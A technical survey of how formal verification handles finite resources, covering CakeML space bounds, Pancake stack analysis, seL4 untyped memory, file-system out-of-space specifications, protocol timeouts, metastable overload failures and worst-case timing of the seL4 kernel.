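Garbage collection makes heap use harder to predict, because a program can keep requesting memory forever and still be safe if it never needs too much at once. *Do you have space for dessert?* (Gómez Londoño, Åman Pohjola and colleagues, 2020) presented the first method for proving how much memory is enough for a program in a garbage-collected language. The method is a *cost semantics*, a definition of how programs run that also measures the resources they use.

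Gómez-Londoño and colleagues had to decide where in the compiler to measure space use. CakeML makes more than 40 passes over a program, and many of them change how much space it needs. A measure defined on the source would have to be very loose or else reproduce the compiler's optimisations. The researchers chose DataLang, an intermediate language about halfway through. By then the compiler has made most of its optimisations, but a proof does not yet have to deal with individual memory addresses. To count the stack as well, they compile the program further and read off the size of each stack frame.

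The measurement updates a true-or-false flag, which Gomez-Londoño and Myreen describe in *A flat reachability-based measure for CakeML's cost semantics*. Whenever the program is about to use k more units of heap, the rule is

safe := safe and (live data + k ≤ heap limit).

Data are live if the program can still reach them from its variables, its unfinished calls or other live data. Other data do not count, because the garbage collector can remove them. Once the flag becomes false, it stays false. A similar rule covers the stack.

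A program that builds the list [1, 2, 3] needs nine units of heap, because each of the three cells takes one unit for a header, one for the number and one for a link to the next cell. If the heap limit is 100 and 90 units are already live, the total becomes 99 and the flag stays true. If 92 units are already live, the total becomes 101 and the flag becomes false. If the program then makes a pair whose two halves are both this list, the pair adds only three units, because the measure counts shared data once.

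To prove a program safe, a verifier shows that the flag never becomes false for a chosen limit. The early exits then disappear from the compiler theorem, and it becomes an equality:

behaviours of the machine code = behaviours of the source.

Liveness properties now carry over to the machine code too. Gómez-Londoño gives the example of a function that prints "yes" and then calls itself, so that it prints for ever. The call is a tail call, so the stack does not grow, and the proof shows that the machine code also prints for ever. If the function called itself before printing, it would fill the stack without printing anything.

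The safety condition also excludes early exits that happen because a program tries to create an object too long for its length field to record, or to use an instruction the processor lacks, such as a floating-point instruction.

The equality assumes that the operating system supplies the memory it grants. A CakeML program requests all its memory at the start, so no request can be refused partway through, but an operating system that over-commits could still fail to supply the memory later. The proof also does not count memory used by functions in other languages that the program calls.

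The main obstacle is the amount of work a proof takes. The 2020 paper proved bounds for only a few short programs, including one that generates pseudorandom numbers. Part of the difficulty was the measuring function, which traversed the data and added up their sizes in a single pass, keeping a list of what it had already seen. Each value's result depended on the values before it, so it was awkward to prove even that measuring x and then y gives the same total as measuring y and then x.

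Gómez-Londoño and Myreen separated the two jobs. Their version first finds the set of all reachable objects and then adds up their sizes. The total is the same, but the order of the objects no longer matters because a set has no order. Gómez-Londoño reports that the change made the proof files almost 30% shorter. The proofs are still laborious, and Gómez-Londoño lists automation and new languages restricted enough to make the question easier as future work.

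### Restricting the language

Pancake is a language of roughly this kind, built on the lower half of the CakeML compiler. Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues designed it for device drivers and similar low-level code (*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*, 2025). A Pancake program has no equivalent of `malloc`. The programmer fixes the size of its global memory in advance, and only the stack changes size as the program runs.

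If every recursive call in a program is a tail call, the compiler can calculate the most stack space the program will ever use, and it outputs this number with the machine code. Loops meet this condition because the compiler turns them into tail-recursive functions and later into simple jumps. Zhao and colleagues proved that a stack of the predicted size is sufficient. With a stack of that size, the machine code has exactly the same observable inputs and outputs as the source, so safety and liveness properties carry over.

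The researchers used Pancake to write and verify a LionsOS driver for a common Ethernet card. LionsOS is an operating system based on seL4. The work took about three person-months and was done by someone with no earlier experience of verification. The compiler proof still has a gap because its top-level theorem covers only programs that start at their main function, while LionsOS calls a driver through several functions.

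A programmer who keeps recursive calls in tail position gets the stack bound without writing a proof. Without `malloc`, programmers must choose the size of every buffer themselves. A driver written this way can't run out of heap, but it can still receive more packets than its fixed buffers will hold. Its functional specification must therefore include how it responds, for instance by dropping the packet or making the sender wait.

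### A kernel without a heap

An operating-system kernel has the further problem that its memory use depends on what other programs do. It must store a record for each thread and tables for each program's address space. A conventional kernel takes this memory from its own common pool, so one program can use up the pool by creating many threads, and the kernel may then have to refuse requests from others.

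seL4 has no such pool. When it has finished starting up, it gives all the memory it does not need to the first user program. That program receives *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that carry the right to use something, for regions of *untyped* memory. To create a thread, a program calls `seL4_Untyped_Retype` and specifies a region for which it holds a capability. The kernel checks that the region has enough free space and turns part of it into the thread's record. If there is too little space, the call returns an error. The program that holds the original capability can later revoke everything made from it and use the memory again.

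Suppose a program has 64 kibibytes of untyped memory and each object it wants takes one kibibyte. It can create 64 objects, and the kernel refuses the 65th. Another program with its own region can still create objects. The kernel never has to find memory during an operation, and no program can use up memory that the kernel has set aside for another. The design also removes a shared pool that one program could use to signal to another by changing how full it is.

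The functional correctness proof covers these checks and the resulting errors, so running out of untyped memory is an ordinary outcome in seL4's model. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular request will succeed. That depends on how much memory the system's designer gave the program and what the program has already done with it.

User programs therefore have to solve the problem that the kernel avoids. A file server, for example, needs some memory for every client that opens a file. If it uses its own, a client that opens too many files can exhaust it and leave none for the others, just as in a conventional kernel. The designer can set a quota for each client or require clients to supply the memory. If clients supply it, the server must handle the case where a client revokes memory the server is still using.

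## How do file system models treat a full disk?

Programs that share a disk usually learn that it is full only when a call fails. POSIX, the standard for Unix system calls, defines the error code `ENOSPC` for this case. Anyone who specifies a file system has to decide when a call may return it. The main published specifications either don't model a full disk or allow the error at almost any time.

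### Leaving it out

*SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015) does not model a full disk. It specifies the results that POSIX allows for a sequence of file system calls, with variants for Linux, OS X and FreeBSD, and uses this model to test real file systems. A test program makes the calls and records what each one returns. A checker then works through the record, tracking every model state the file system could be in. After each result it discards the states that could not have led there, and if none remain, the file system has broken the specification. In one test, which tried to rename an empty directory to the name of a non-empty one, a remote file system returned "operation not permitted", where the model allowed only "already exists" or "not empty".

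The model, which was used in 21,070 tests on about 40 configurations, does not cover free space or the exhaustion of *inodes*, the records that a file system keeps for each file and directory. It also leaves out `ENOMEM` (out of memory) and `EIO` (a physical I/O error) because, given only what the model describes, they could occur at any time. This is sensible for a testing tool, because a checker that accepted such an error after every call would never catch a file system returning it wrongly. But the omission also limits the proofs. In one theorem, about an earlier version of the model, the state before a call determines whether the call succeeds, provided no resource limit makes it fail.

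The tests still exposed a bug that can fill a disk. The model tracks each file's link count (the number of names it has), and posixovl, a layer that adds POSIX features to simpler file systems, sometimes failed to reduce this count after a rename. Ridge and colleagues then wrote a short program that repeatedly created 64-megabyte files and deleted them by renaming. The disk ended up full but had no files on it, and unmounting it did not free the space.

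### Allowing it at any time

In *A Formal Model of a Virtual Filesystem Switch*, Ernst, Schellhorn and colleagues (2012) first assumed infinite, perfect storage, then allowed most operations to fail. Each of these operations either runs its normal code or returns an error from a list. The model is too abstract to show exactly when such errors arise.

BilbyFs, a file system for flash storage that runs inside Linux, has a more detailed specification. Amani and Murray (2015), in *Specifying a Realistic File System*, set out what can happen when a program creates a file:

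1. If the file system is in read-only mode, the call returns `eRoFs`.
2. If the file system has run out of inode numbers, the call returns `eNFile`. (The POSIX code of that name means too many open files.)
3. If reading the parent directory fails, the call passes on the error.
4. Adding the name to the directory succeeds or returns `eNameTooLong`.
5. Recording the directory's new size succeeds or returns `eOverflow`.
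6. Storing the changes succeeds or returns `eIO`, `eNoSpc` or `eNoMem`.

Steps 4 and 5 are free choices, so a file system that rejected the name `a` as too long would satisfy the specification. BilbyFs keeps recent changes in a queue in memory and writes them to flash later. In step 6, the call must report success if the whole queue, including the new change, has reached the flash. Otherwise it may report an error, but must then drop the new change. An implementation therefore can't allocate memory after it finishes writing, because the specification wouldn't let it report a failed allocation.

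Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, in *Specifying Crash Safety for Storage Systems*, describe the approach behind the crash-safe file system FSCQ. Their specification for creating a file has two parts:

- The call returns an error and leaves the directory tree unchanged, or it returns OK and the tree contains the new file.
- If the computer crashes during the call, the tree after recovery is either the old one or the new one.

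The first part sets no condition on the error. The researchers acknowledge that their specification "allows all writes to return ENOSPC".

### A file system that refuses every write

A hypothetical file system, RefuseFS, answers every request to create or write a file with `ENOSPC` and never touches the disk. It is crash-safe because it never accepts data that it could lose, and it meets both conditions above. Every call returns an error and leaves the tree unchanged, which satisfies the first condition, and the tree after a crash is the old one, which satisfies the second.

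RefuseFS can also satisfy BilbyFs's rules for creating files. The new change never reaches the flash, so the specification always permits `eNoSpc`. The only call RefuseFS can't refuse is `fsync`, which forces queued changes onto storage. The specification requires `fsync` to succeed when the queue is empty, and RefuseFS can meet this requirement by doing nothing.

A file system that wrongly refuses only a few writes is harder to spot than RefuseFS, and the specification permits it for the same reason. Chen and colleagues cite a 2004 patch for a bug in ext2 and ext3, two Linux file systems, that returned `ENOSPC` while space was available. Their own specification would have allowed this bug. They add that specifications can easily permit a file system to lose track of disk blocks after a crash, as happened in btrfs.

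Another of their examples is a 2011 patch to ext4, which had mishandled running out of blocks during a rename. The loose specification does help here, because it requires a rename that returns an error to leave the tree unchanged. Real systems do break the rule that a failed call changes nothing. Ridge and colleagues found that FreeBSD could return an error from `open` after replacing a symbolic link with a new file. A specification like FSCQ's therefore constrains what a file system does when it reports that the disk is full, but does not require the report to be true.

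### What would a stronger specification count?

The obvious repair is to add the number of free blocks to the model's state and permit `ENOSPC` only when

free blocks < blocks needed.

Chen and colleagues class false out-of-space errors as a liveness problem, which they found cumbersome to specify. If the model's state included the amount of free space, a false error would violate a safety property, because a single step would be enough to show it. The difficulty is working out how much space is free and how much an operation needs.

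Suppose an inode has room for the addresses of a file's first 12 blocks, and any further addresses go into a separate index block. The number of blocks needed to write one byte then depends on where the byte goes:

| Position of the byte | New blocks needed |
|---|---|
| In a block the file already has | 0 |
| In a new fifth block | 1 |
| In a new thirteenth block | 2 |

If one block is free, the file system must accept the second write but may refuse the third. The specification now contains the number 12. If the designers change the layout, the specification changes too, and the proofs of programs that relied on it may also have to change. A file system that never overwrites data in place needs a new block even for the first write.

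*Metis* (Liu, Adkar and colleagues, 2024) ran the same calls on two file systems and looked for differences in behaviour. Devices of equal size did not give equal usable space, because file systems differ in how much they use for their own records and hold in reserve, so *Metis* had to add dummy files until the free space matched. It also used the smallest device each file system would accept, partly to make `ENOSPC` easier to trigger.

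Metis, which checks a file system by comparing it with another, found 12 potential bugs in five file systems. BetrFS reported the wrong number of free blocks, and NILFS2 failed to free space on a small device. Developers had confirmed the BetrFS bug but not the NILFS2 one. The comparison needs no written specification, but it misses any fault that both file systems share. Metis also could not find bugs that appear only after a crash.

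A flash file system writes the new version of a block somewhere else and leaves the old version behind. Later, its *garbage collector* copies the data still in use out of a region and erases the whole region. The space available for the next write therefore depends on how much space the collector has already freed, and the collector itself needs empty space to copy into. *CertiFlash* (2026), which presents a framework for verifying the software inside solid-state drives, lists Flashix as a file system whose proofs include garbage collection and *wear levelling*, which spreads writes evenly over the chip. However, proving that a collector preserves data does not by itself prove that it will free enough space in time.

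A specification could omit much of this detail by requiring a write to succeed whenever free space exceeds a generous bound, such as twice the size of the write plus a fixed reserve. Below the bound, the file system could refuse any write. This would exclude RefuseFS without prescribing the layout. The specification would still rely on a count of free space, which other programs can change at any moment and which one program could use to signal to another.

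### Counting inside a verified kernel

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) contains the fullest recent attempt at this kind of counting. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with a file system, in 102 days, with AI agents writing most of the proofs. In their specification, a single processor owns the count of free memory pages during start-up, and a request for memory must succeed if the count is above zero. After start-up, all the processors can allocate memory, no processor owns the count, and any request may fail. A count can guarantee that a request will succeed only if the requester has exclusive control of the resource, as a program on seL4 can have over a region of untyped memory.

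Finite limits sometimes made the proof possible. The kernel counts the references to each open file without checking whether the counter overflows. The proof gives every process a fixed number of tokens, one for each slot in its table of open files, and each reference uses one up, so the counter can't exceed the number of tokens. Finite memory also rules out a crash that a malicious program file seemed able to cause while loading, because the kernel would first have to allocate more physical memory than the machine has. That argument would fail with an infinite memory like the one in CompCert's model.

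Disk blocks were the hardest resource to count. xv6 records changes in a fixed-size log before copying them to their final places, so each system call can use only a limited number of log blocks. The first version of the proof counted every write to the log, and the total exceeded that limit. Deleting a large file may change the same block of the free-space map many times, but the log stores that block only once. The proof therefore had to track which blocks a call had already logged.

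Even that was not enough for looking up a path such as `/a/../b/../c/..`. If another process deletes those directories during the lookup, the lookup may hold the last reference to each one and have to finish the deletion itself. However many deletions a long path involves, the lookup stays within its log budget only because the other process has already logged the same inodes. An exact bound on one call thus depends on what other calls have written.

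Programs do not see this accounting. xv6's specification gives them a view of the file system that links each inode number to a file, directory or device and its link count. This view has no count of free blocks. It also leaves out files that one process has deleted while another still has them open, although these files still occupy space. The main theorem covers only safety. It permits certain errors, such as a failure to start the shell for lack of memory, and does not require the system to produce any output. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 to check that it responds. Running RefuseFS would likewise reveal the problem with it.

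### When is the data on the disk?

With delayed writes, a program can receive a success message before the disk turns out to be full. Suppose three programs each create a file on BilbyFs, all three calls succeed, and the changes A, B and C wait in a queue to be written to disk. One program then calls `fsync`. The specification lets the file system write none of the changes, A alone, A and B, or all three. If all three are written, `fsync` must report success. Otherwise `fsync` returns `eIO`, `eNoMem`, `eNoSpc` or `eOverflow`.

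If only A reaches the flash and `fsync` returns `eNoSpc`, the error indicates that something failed, but not which changes are safe. The program that receives the error may even be the one that created A, because `fsync` in this model flushes the whole queue, not just one file. The call does not notify the other two programs. All three files remain visible because the file system's current state includes the queue. If the error is `eIO`, the file system also becomes read-only and every later `fsync` returns `eRoFs`, so `fsync` can no longer save B and C, which exist only in memory.

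The specification doesn't limit how long a change may wait if nobody calls `fsync`, or how long a flush may take when somebody does. The state includes the current time, but BilbyFs uses it for things like file timestamps. The specification is also too abstract to include the size of the queue. Amani and Murray leave out the state after a crash, concurrent calls and Linux's own caches as well. They had completed the proof only for `fsync`.

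The first version of FSCQ avoided most of these questions by waiting for the disk at the end of every operation, which is slow. *Certifying a Crash-safe File System* (Chen, 2016) added precise specifications of `fsync` and of `fdatasync`, the call in which CrashMonkey found lost data. FSCQ's successor, DFSCQ, also covers writes that bypass the log for speed (Chen, Chajed and colleagues, *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree specification*). *SquirrelFS* (2024) uses persistent memory, which is fast enough for every change to be durable by the time its call returns.

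A disk can also have its own cache and acknowledge data before storing it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that xv6's driver never enables the feature that would permit this, so under their model of the disk, an acknowledged write is durable. The record that commits a group of changes fits into one disk sector, so a power failure leaves either the old record or the new one, provided the real disk writes each sector either completely or not at all, as the model assumes.

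An earlier version of their crash theorem was empty because it assumed that the machine restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, not the disk as the crash had left it. An AI agent had noted the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They found out when they asked an agent to file away the finished projects and it replied that crash safety was not finished. In the final theorem, each reboot starts from the disk as the power failure left it.

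## What do protocol models leave out about delay and overload?

A program that uses a slow disk can usually wait, but one that sends a request over a network and gets no reply cannot tell whether the other machine is slow, the other machine has crashed or the network has lost a message. Programmers therefore set a *timeout*, a time limit after which the program stops waiting and treats the request as failed.

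Suppose a shop's server asks a payment service to charge a card and sets a timeout of two seconds. If the reply takes 1.9 seconds, the server records the sale. If the same reply takes 2.1 seconds, the server treats the request as failed and sends it again, although the first charge went through. Unless the payment service recognises the repeat, the customer pays twice.

Many protocol models represent timeouts without a clock, by letting them happen at any moment. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues wanted their model to allow this when they checked CCF, Microsoft's framework for running replicated services on machines that users do not have to trust (*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, 2024). If timeouts and messages can occur in any order, a safety result covers slow networks as well as fast ones.

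But the model then also includes runs in which nothing useful happens. CCF's servers elect a leader, and followers call a new election if they hear nothing from it for a while. If their timers always run out too soon, they can hold elections forever. If a leader can send messages but not receive them, its followers' timers never run out, so they don't call an election and the service stops although every machine is working. CCF's leaders therefore step down if they have not heard from enough servers within a set period.

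### What "eventually" promises

One wrong reply is enough to refute a safety property, which only rules out bad events. No finite trace can refute a liveness claim, such as that every request eventually gets a reply, because the reply might still come. In temporal logic, which describes how a system's state changes over a run, the claim is

□(request → ◇reply),

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "now or at some later point". Neither symbol refers to seconds, so a service that takes a century to reply satisfies the formula.

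"Every request gets a reply within five seconds" is a safety property, because one request left unanswered for five seconds violates it. The model needs a clock to express this property. Proving it also requires upper limits on message delays and on the code's running time on a particular machine.

IronFleet's developers proved liveness without such numbers. Their replication library, IronRSL, guarantees that a client who keeps sending a request to all the replicas eventually gets a reply. The proof assumes that:

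- a quorum of replicas (enough to make decisions) keep running their main loops at some minimum frequency;
- these replicas never run out of memory;
- the network eventually starts delivering messages among them within a bounded time.

IronKV divides data among several servers. Its developers proved that a message-delivery component eventually delivers every message if each server's main loop runs infinitely often and the network eventually delivers any message that a server sends infinitely often.

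Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since no agreement protocol can guarantee progress under arbitrary conditions. But overload can break IronFleet's assumptions, because a busy replica may run its main loop too rarely and a congested network may deliver messages too late. The theorem then no longer guarantees that clients get replies. Even when the assumptions hold, it gives no upper bound on how long clients wait.

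### An old plan that overwrote a new one

Delay can also cause a safety failure. On 19 October 2025, programs in one of Amazon's main cloud regions could not find DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces the fault to the automation that maintained the service's DNS records, which translate its name into network addresses.

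A program called the Planner regularly produced new plans for these records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied the plans. Before starting, an Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A checks plan 100, finds that it is the newest, and starts to apply it. Unusual delays force it to retry several updates.
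2. The Planner produces many more plans. Enactor B takes plan 140 and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 140.
4. A reaches DynamoDB's main regional record and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. Its check is now out of date.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 100, which is in use. Every address for the service disappears.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could repair the record. Engineers had to restore the DNS information themselves, and they finished more than two and a half hours after the failure began.

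The design worked only if the result of A's check was still true when A wrote the record. It usually was, because applying a plan was usually quick. A modeller could find this fault without a clock by treating the check and the write as separate steps and allowing any delay between them. The fault would not appear in a model that combined them into one indivisible step, as the file-write model does with a whole file operation. If an Enactor compared plan numbers inside the transaction that changed the record, an old plan could not overwrite a new one, however slow the Enactor was.

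### Models with clocks

Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues, in *Engineering with Logic*, built a model that does include time. It covers TCP, a protocol that underlies the web and email, and the sockets interface through which programs use it. The model describes one machine by transitions of the form

h —l→ h′,

where h and h′ are states of the machine. The label l may be a call from a program, a message sent or received, an internal step or the passage of time.

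If a machine must resend an unacknowledged message between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds after first sending it, a timed model accepts a trace in which the machine resends after 1.1 seconds. It rejects a trace in which the machine resends after 0.3 seconds or sends nothing for two seconds. A model without time would accept all three traces.

The researchers recorded several thousand traces from FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP and used a checker to test whether the model allowed each one. When the model did not allow a trace, they either corrected the model or classed the behaviour as a bug. They found several bugs and many differences between the systems.

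Bishop and colleagues' specification runs to 386 typeset pages, but it omits routing inside the network and treats calls as exchanges of values instead of as C code that shares memory with the operating system. The team checked TCP's detailed behaviour mainly against FreeBSD. The model includes failures caused by resource limits, but the team describes that part as "not well-validated". They did not try to prove that any implementation meets the specification. The model can show that a machine responds correctly to a late acknowledgement, but a connection that keeps losing and resending messages may follow every rule and still be too slow to be useful.

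Research on *congestion control* addresses that question. A congestion-control algorithm decides how fast a machine sends data, using signs such as lost messages and rising delays. In *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (2021), Arun and colleagues introduced CCAC, a tool that either proves a claim about an algorithm, such as that it uses at least half of a link's capacity, or finds network behaviour that violates it. The model network has one bottleneck of fixed capacity, but may add delays in any pattern up to a limit. They applied CCAC to AIMD, Copa and BBR, and found behaviour they had not expected.

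A successor, *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (2022), concerns algorithms that try to keep delays short. On a steady link, such an algorithm settles into a narrow range of delays. Arun and colleagues proved that if delays unrelated to congestion vary by more than twice the width of that range, one connection may get almost no capacity while another takes nearly all of it, because the algorithm cannot distinguish these delays from those caused by congestion. Both papers show that harmful patterns of delay exist, but not how often real networks produce them.

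### Retries that outlast their cause

Overload can continue after its original cause has gone. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example simple enough to work through by hand. A server can handle 10 requests a second and hold 150 in its queue. Clients send 5 new requests a second, so the server is idle half the time. They wait 5 seconds for each reply and retry up to five times.

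New requests rise to 15 a second for ten minutes. The queue grows by 15 − 10 = 5 requests a second, so after 10 seconds it holds 50. A request that joins it then waits 50 ÷ 10 = 5 seconds, which is the timeout. Clients start to retry, and the queue soon reaches 150, a 15-second wait.

New requests then fall back to 5 a second, but the wait is still three times the timeout. Clients give up and try again, while the server keeps processing the requests they abandoned. Each new request can lead to six attempts, so up to 5 × 6 = 30 attempts a second arrive at a server that can handle 10, and the queue stays full. In the researchers' simulation, the system remained stuck after the surge, although new requests arrived at only half the rate the server could handle.

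A shorter queue prevents this:

| | Queue limit 150 | Queue limit 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait when the queue is full | 15 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Typical result for an accepted request | Client gives up first | Reply arrives in time |
| Attempts per second after the surge | Up to 30 | About 5 |
| Outcome in simulation | Stuck | Recovers |

With a limit of 35, the server turns away more requests during the surge but accepts only as many as it can answer in time. After the surge, the queue shrinks by about 5 requests a second and is empty in about 7 seconds. A larger buffer fixed one of Verdi's packet bugs, but here it adds to the delay.

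A functional model of this server would show nothing wrong, because every reply is correct and the protocol permits every retry.

### How common are these failures?

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave such episodes a common name and framework. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour then keeps it there. Brooker (2021) thought the paper overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

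For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues read hundreds of incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents, and engineers had to reduce the load directly in more than half. The researchers often had to rely on their own judgement because the reports lacked detail. Companies tend to publish reports only on serious outages, so the study does not show how often milder cases occur.

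Engineers often accept the risk because it saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times its capacity.

Amazon's October outage had a similar phase. The system that manages EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, keeps a temporary lease on each physical server. Many leases expired while the DynamoDB database was unreachable. When the database came back, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and reports that its engineers had no established recovery procedure. They limited incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines, which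 emptied their queues. The last leases were restored about three hours after the database recovered.

### Modelling the trap

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, model a server by two numbers: u, the requests in the system, and v, the requests waiting to be retried. New requests arrive at an average rate λ, the server finishes them at rate μ, and r(u) is the probability that a new request will time out. The main changes are:

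- at rate λ(1 − r(u)), a request arrives that will be answered in time, and u rises by 1;
- at rate λr(u), a request arrives that will time out, and both u and v rise by 1;
- at rate μ, the server finishes a request, and u falls by 1;
- at a rate proportional to v, clients resend requests, and u rises by 1.

When the queue is short, r(u) is close to zero and the server keeps up as long as λ is less than μ, but when the queue is long, most requests time out and the retries keep it long. In the model without retries, the queue's length doesn't affect whether it tends to empty or grow.

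In the main example, new requests arrive at 9.5 a second (λ), the server can process 10 a second (μ), and requests time out after 9 seconds. After a surge to 20 requests a second, the simulated queue was still full 600 seconds later. Reducing new requests to 8 a second let the queue recover quickly.

Alvaro and colleagues also proved that a full queue in their model eventually drains with probability 1, so the liveness property "the queue eventually drains" is true even of a system that is stuck. For a pair of servers based on an industrial service, they calculated that the effects of the starting state would take about 10⁷ seconds (roughly 116 days) to fade.

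The model replaces individual requests and timers with averages, and its first predictions did not match the results of the team's more detailed simulator. To make the two match, the researchers had to raise the model's timeout from 9 seconds to 10.54 and lower its arrival rate from 9.5 to 9.43.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, look for the cause in how components interact. They give each component a number that measures how far it is from a good state, such as

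overload = max(0, Q − s),

where Q is the length of the server's queue and s is the number of requests it can handle in one step. A component's own actions never increase its own number. A *metastable fault* is a cycle of components in which each one's attempt to recover can set back the next. Retries lengthen the server's queue, for example, while the server's answers to old retries do nothing for clients whose requests are still waiting. The researchers proved that every metastable failure, as they define it, requires such a cycle. The cycle alone is not enough, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the components act.

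In their version of the retry example, the server can handle 35 requests a step, and clients send 30 new requests a step and retry unanswered ones every four steps. If the server gave new requests priority over retries, it could recover without extra capacity. A functional specification that doesn't set the order in which requests are handled therefore can't be used to tell whether the system will recover.

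Farahbakhsh and colleagues also studied an incident at a large gaming platform. A manager program put to sleep any server that failed to send its regular "heartbeat" message, and woke another to replace it. After some servers crashed, the rest became too busy to send heartbeats, so the manager treated them as crashed and put them to sleep. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so the servers still awake became even busier and missed heartbeats too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

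The researchers redesigned the manager to delay its sleep commands, and proved that the new version recovers if

sleep delay > wake-up time + heartbeat timeout.

If waking a server takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds before putting a silent server to sleep. The new manager differs from the old one only in when it acts. The proof assumes that crashes eventually stop, that commands arrive reliably, and that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. Engineers must also measure the wake-up time, and the guarantee may fail if a server later takes longer to wake than they measured.

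### Can such models be useful without predicting real load?

Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore competition for processors, thread scheduling and load-balancer behaviour, any of which could affect whether a real service gets stuck. When they ran their example on real cloud infrastructure with a dummy service, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation. They write that modelling results have little practical value until engineers confirm them on the actual system.

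They use the models to decide what to test. A stress test of a real service takes hours or more, so nobody can try every combination of queue length, timeout and load. The mathematical model takes seconds per combination, so the team can run it thousands of times. They can then check a few dozen cases in simulation and give engineers one configuration that should make the real service fail. If the prediction is wrong, the engineers have wasted only one test. The models can also suggest design changes, such as the shorter queue.

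CCF's developers also used a model to improve their tests. Howard and colleagues checked traces from the C++ code against their specification and found six subtle bugs in the design and code before any could affect production.

This defence works well when a model predicts a failure, because engineers can try to reproduce it. It is weaker when a model predicts that a service will recover, because the cause of the trouble may be missing from the model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident that began when an air-conditioning system failed. A server overheated, and a temperature controller put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. A model of only queues, timeouts and retries would have missed this loop because it did not include temperature.

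## Can an operating system's response time be proved?

The proof about the gaming platform's manager relied on a measured wake-up time. In a car or a medical implant, a measured maximum is not enough, because the worst case may never come up in testing. *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (Blackham, Shi and colleagues, 2011) mentions upper bounds for RTLinux that were based on measurements and later turned out to be invalid. Engineers call a system *hard real-time* if it must never miss a deadline. For such a system they need the worst-case execution time (WCET), or at least an upper bound on it that holds for every possible run.

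In *It's Time for Trustworthy Systems*, Heiser, Murray and Klein give the example of an implant that runs a life-support program alongside network software for monitoring. The network software may be faulty, and it can call the kernel at any moment. If a sensor raises an *interrupt*, a signal that needs the processor's attention, during such a call, the life-support program has to wait until the kernel finishes or suspends the call. The designers therefore need to know the longest the kernel can keep it waiting.

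### From machine code to a time bound

WCET analysis works on the compiled binary, because a compiler may merge, reorder or remove parts of the source. It has five steps:

1. **Recover the control flow.** A tool divides the instructions into *basic blocks*, which always run from start to finish, and records which block can follow which.
2. **Bound the loops.** Each loop needs a maximum number of rounds, or the longest path would be infinite.
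3. **Exclude impossible paths.** Some routes through the blocks can't occur because they need contradictory conditions.
4. **Model the processor.** A model of the caches and the pipeline (which works on several instructions at once) gives the most clock cycles each block can take.
5. **Take the longest path.** A solver finds the remaining route with the highest total.

Suppose a routine spends 50 cycles starting up and then handles a message. If the message is long, the routine copies it in a loop of at most 10 rounds, at 60 cycles a round, and then sends a receipt, which takes 30 cycles. If the message is short, the routine copies it in 40 cycles and processes it immediately, which takes 500. The code tests the message's length twice, once before copying and once afterwards, so its control flow contains four paths:

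| Copying | Next step | Total cycles | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long message, 600 | Receipt, 30 | 680 | Yes |
| Long message, 600 | Processing, 500 | 1,150 | No |
| Short message, 40 | Receipt, 30 | 120 | No |
| Short message, 40 | Processing, 500 | 590 | Yes |

An analysis that leaves out the link between the two tests gives a bound of 1,150 cycles, which is 69% higher than the correct answer of 680.

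A real kernel has far too many paths to list. Analysts instead write the total time as a sum and ask a solver to maximise it. Let L be 1 if the routine takes the long-message branch, S be 1 if it takes the short-message branch, n be the number of loop rounds, R be 1 if it sends a receipt and P be 1 if it processes the message. The solver maximises

50 + 60n + 40S + 30R + 500P

subject to L + S = 1, R + P = 1 and n ≤ 10L. These constraints still allow 1,150 cycles. Adding L + P ≤ 1, which rules out processing a long message, brings the maximum down to 680.

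### The first bounds for seL4

Blackham and colleagues applied this method to all of seL4. The kernel runs with interrupts switched off and checks for pending interrupts only at chosen *preemption points* in its long operations. This design makes the kernel easier to verify, but an interrupt may have to wait as long as the longest stretch between checks.

Several features the developers introduced for the correctness proof also helped with the timing analysis. The kernel never stores pointers to functions, so a tool can work out where every jump leads. Because the proof guarantees that every kernel call ends, the researchers could ignore any infinite loops. The tool gave each call its own copy of the function, which increased the number of basic blocks from 2,384 in the binary to about 400,000. Solving the resulting equations took about four hours.

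The hardware was a board with an Arm Cortex-A8 processor running at 800 MHz. The researchers switched off its second-level cache, branch prediction and speculative prefetching, so the bounds apply only with those features off. They then built test cases to follow the worst paths they had found, and timed them on the board:

| Reason for entering the kernel | Computed bound (µs) | Measured time (µs) |
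|---|---|---|
| System call, any kind allowed | 1,634.8 | 305.2 |
| System call, mainly messaging allowed | 387.4 | 46.4 |
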